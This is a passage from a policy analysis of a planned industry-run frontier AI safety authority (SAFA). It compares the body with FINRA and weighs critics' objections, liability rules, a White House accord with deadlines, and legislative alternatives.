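The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced that SAFA has opened. It is unclear who else will join, who will choose the board, and how the body will relate to the Frontier Model Forum, to which all three founders belong.

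### What the planned authority would lack

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary; three companies are planning it |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | Its own standards, with no government approval |
| Checking | FINRA's examiners | Outside testers and auditors; its own testing is undecided |
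| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Appeals | A FINRA council, the SEC and the courts | Not announced |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from more than 3,000 members | Not announced; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Not announced |

Expulsion shows why the first row matters. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, but a developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models and would stop paying dues. If the three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would also cost SAFA a third of its budget, so it would struggle to do so even if it were willing.

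SAFA could still gain power indirectly through its qualifications for auditors. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. If either state accepted SAFA's qualifications, an auditor would need SAFA's approval to get work, and a developer would have to satisfy that auditor to comply with the law. SAFA would then have some of FINRA's influence without oversight from an agency like the SEC.

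Protecting secrets would be a bigger problem for the planned authority than it is for FINRA. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, FINRA's examiners have never found anything that a foreign spy agency would want for its own sake. A frontier test might show exactly how a model breaks into a bank, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They suggest deciding, before the first such finding, what to publish, what to tell only the developer and what to classify.

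### Too much government or too little

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez competes with these companies, but he could still be right. Suppose SAFA's standards cost each developer $20m a year to follow. In the earlier example of five developers, that is 0.03% of the largest developer's revenue and 2% of the smallest's. The large developers could therefore write an expensive standard in good faith and still push a smaller rival out of the market.

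Hassabis's plan partly addresses Gomez's objection, because it exempts every model below the frontier, lets any company qualify and gives open-source developers a voice on the board. Cohere might not have to submit anything for years. But its customers might come to prefer models the authority has approved, and if Cohere reached the frontier, it would have to meet rules its rivals had helped write. SAFA would address the objection better by giving smaller developers board seats before it writes its first standard than by inviting them to join afterwards.

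David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has changed his mind. In July, Kahn reports, he thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. By August he was calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that it was a government approval agency in disguise, would delay models while China caught up, and would end in "pure regulatory capture". His August comments appear in Freedom Bunker's very sympathetic article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

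Money would mostly determine whether models have to queue for testing. Suppose five developers each release six frontier models a year and each test takes the full 30 days. One team can test about 12 models a year, so three teams could handle all 30 models. With two teams, about six models would be waiting by the end of the year, and the last would wait three months before its test began. The developers paying for the body could easily afford a third team, but would be less able to fix a slow approval process.

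In September Sacks wrote that Amodei and Altman already control the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He added that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

The two companies have more close rivals than he suggests. Google is also at or near the frontier, and Kahn wrote in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the top American models. A developer that slowed down alone could lose customers to Google or Moonshot. This risk supports some kind of common rule but also counts against a voluntary SAFA, because Moonshot would not have to join.

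Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Europe is also moving toward product liability. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under these rules, victims of a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless.

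Liability should work well for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a catastrophe because no company can pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100bn caused $1tn of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. A shared body could help by finding the danger before release.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, thinks self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it, and expects an AI version with no agency overseeing it to be weaker still.

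Sacks and Steele were criticising different designs. Without the government, SAFA can't be the licensing agency that Sacks feared in August, but it is exactly what Steele warned against. Adding a regulator would help address Steele's objection but revive Sacks's. Steele's objection is the more serious one for the current plan, because SAFA would start without compulsory members, examiners or a federal supervisor, and FINRA has been accused of going easy on large firms despite having all three.

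Kahn gives the best practical defence, arguing that something like FINRA may be the most the present administration will accept. A weak body could develop tests and train people, and Congress could use both later. But it could also give legislators an excuse to wait. A published date for deciding whether to ask for legal powers would make it easier to believe that Congress will build on the body's work.

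Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers' money should not fund standards writing but should go to shared testing equipment, possibly through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit both funding and model access in the same multi-year agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw one while still providing the other.

This would stop a developer from paying for an easier break-in standard, but somebody else would have to fund the standard, and governments and donors can also withdraw their money. Nguyen and colleagues also want to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test result, which would soon be out of date. That makes sense for models that change every few months, but outside certification of the chemical industry's management practices had no detectable effect on pollution.

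### Other ways to make the advice binding

In September 2026 six companies, including the three behind SAFA, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to the broadcaster CNA (2026).

| Date | What the signatories are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls |
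| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since the test is whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. They do not ensure that the auditors check the same things. One might repeat the break-in test while another reads and approves the company's policy. SAFA could supply a common standard, but it may not open until after the companies have hired their auditors. The accord also has no legal penalty, so a company that missed a date would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

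A president can put considerable pressure on AI developers even without an AI safety law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The developers complied, but because the negotiations were private, rivals could not learn from them how to avoid the same treatment. With a published standard, every developer would know the requirements in advance.

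Congress could write such a standard into law or let an agency set it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary of commerce who enforced it would still need advice from people who know how to test frontier models. The bill leaves out CAISI, so it is less clear where that advice would come from.

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for binding rules. In a June essay, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. In his second essay on pacing, on 30 November, he called for legal limits on AI self-improvement. Those limits would need a technical body to measure the rate of improvement, and influencing that measurement would be worth a great deal of money.

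A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers was less demanding than Anthropic's public position. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill. The payment clause is the easiest to improve, because Gujarat has already tested an alternative that uses a common pool and repeat checks.

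Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and also deal with competition and data protection. They argue that frontier developers depend on cloud computing, search engines and personal data, which American law has left largely unregulated. A broad agency could identify connections that a testing body would miss, but Congress would need to agree on several difficult subjects at once, which could delay the break-in test for years.

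Australia's plan separates the adviser from the enforcer most clearly. If its AI Safety Institute advised that break-in attempts should last three hours, the new regulator could make that a condition of operating in the country and change the requirement when models improved.

Developers might then tell the institute less, for fear that it would report their mistakes to the regulator. The government could reduce that fear by protecting voluntary reports, much as the FAA protects those from airlines. It can still write this protection into the law before any developer has a mistake to report.
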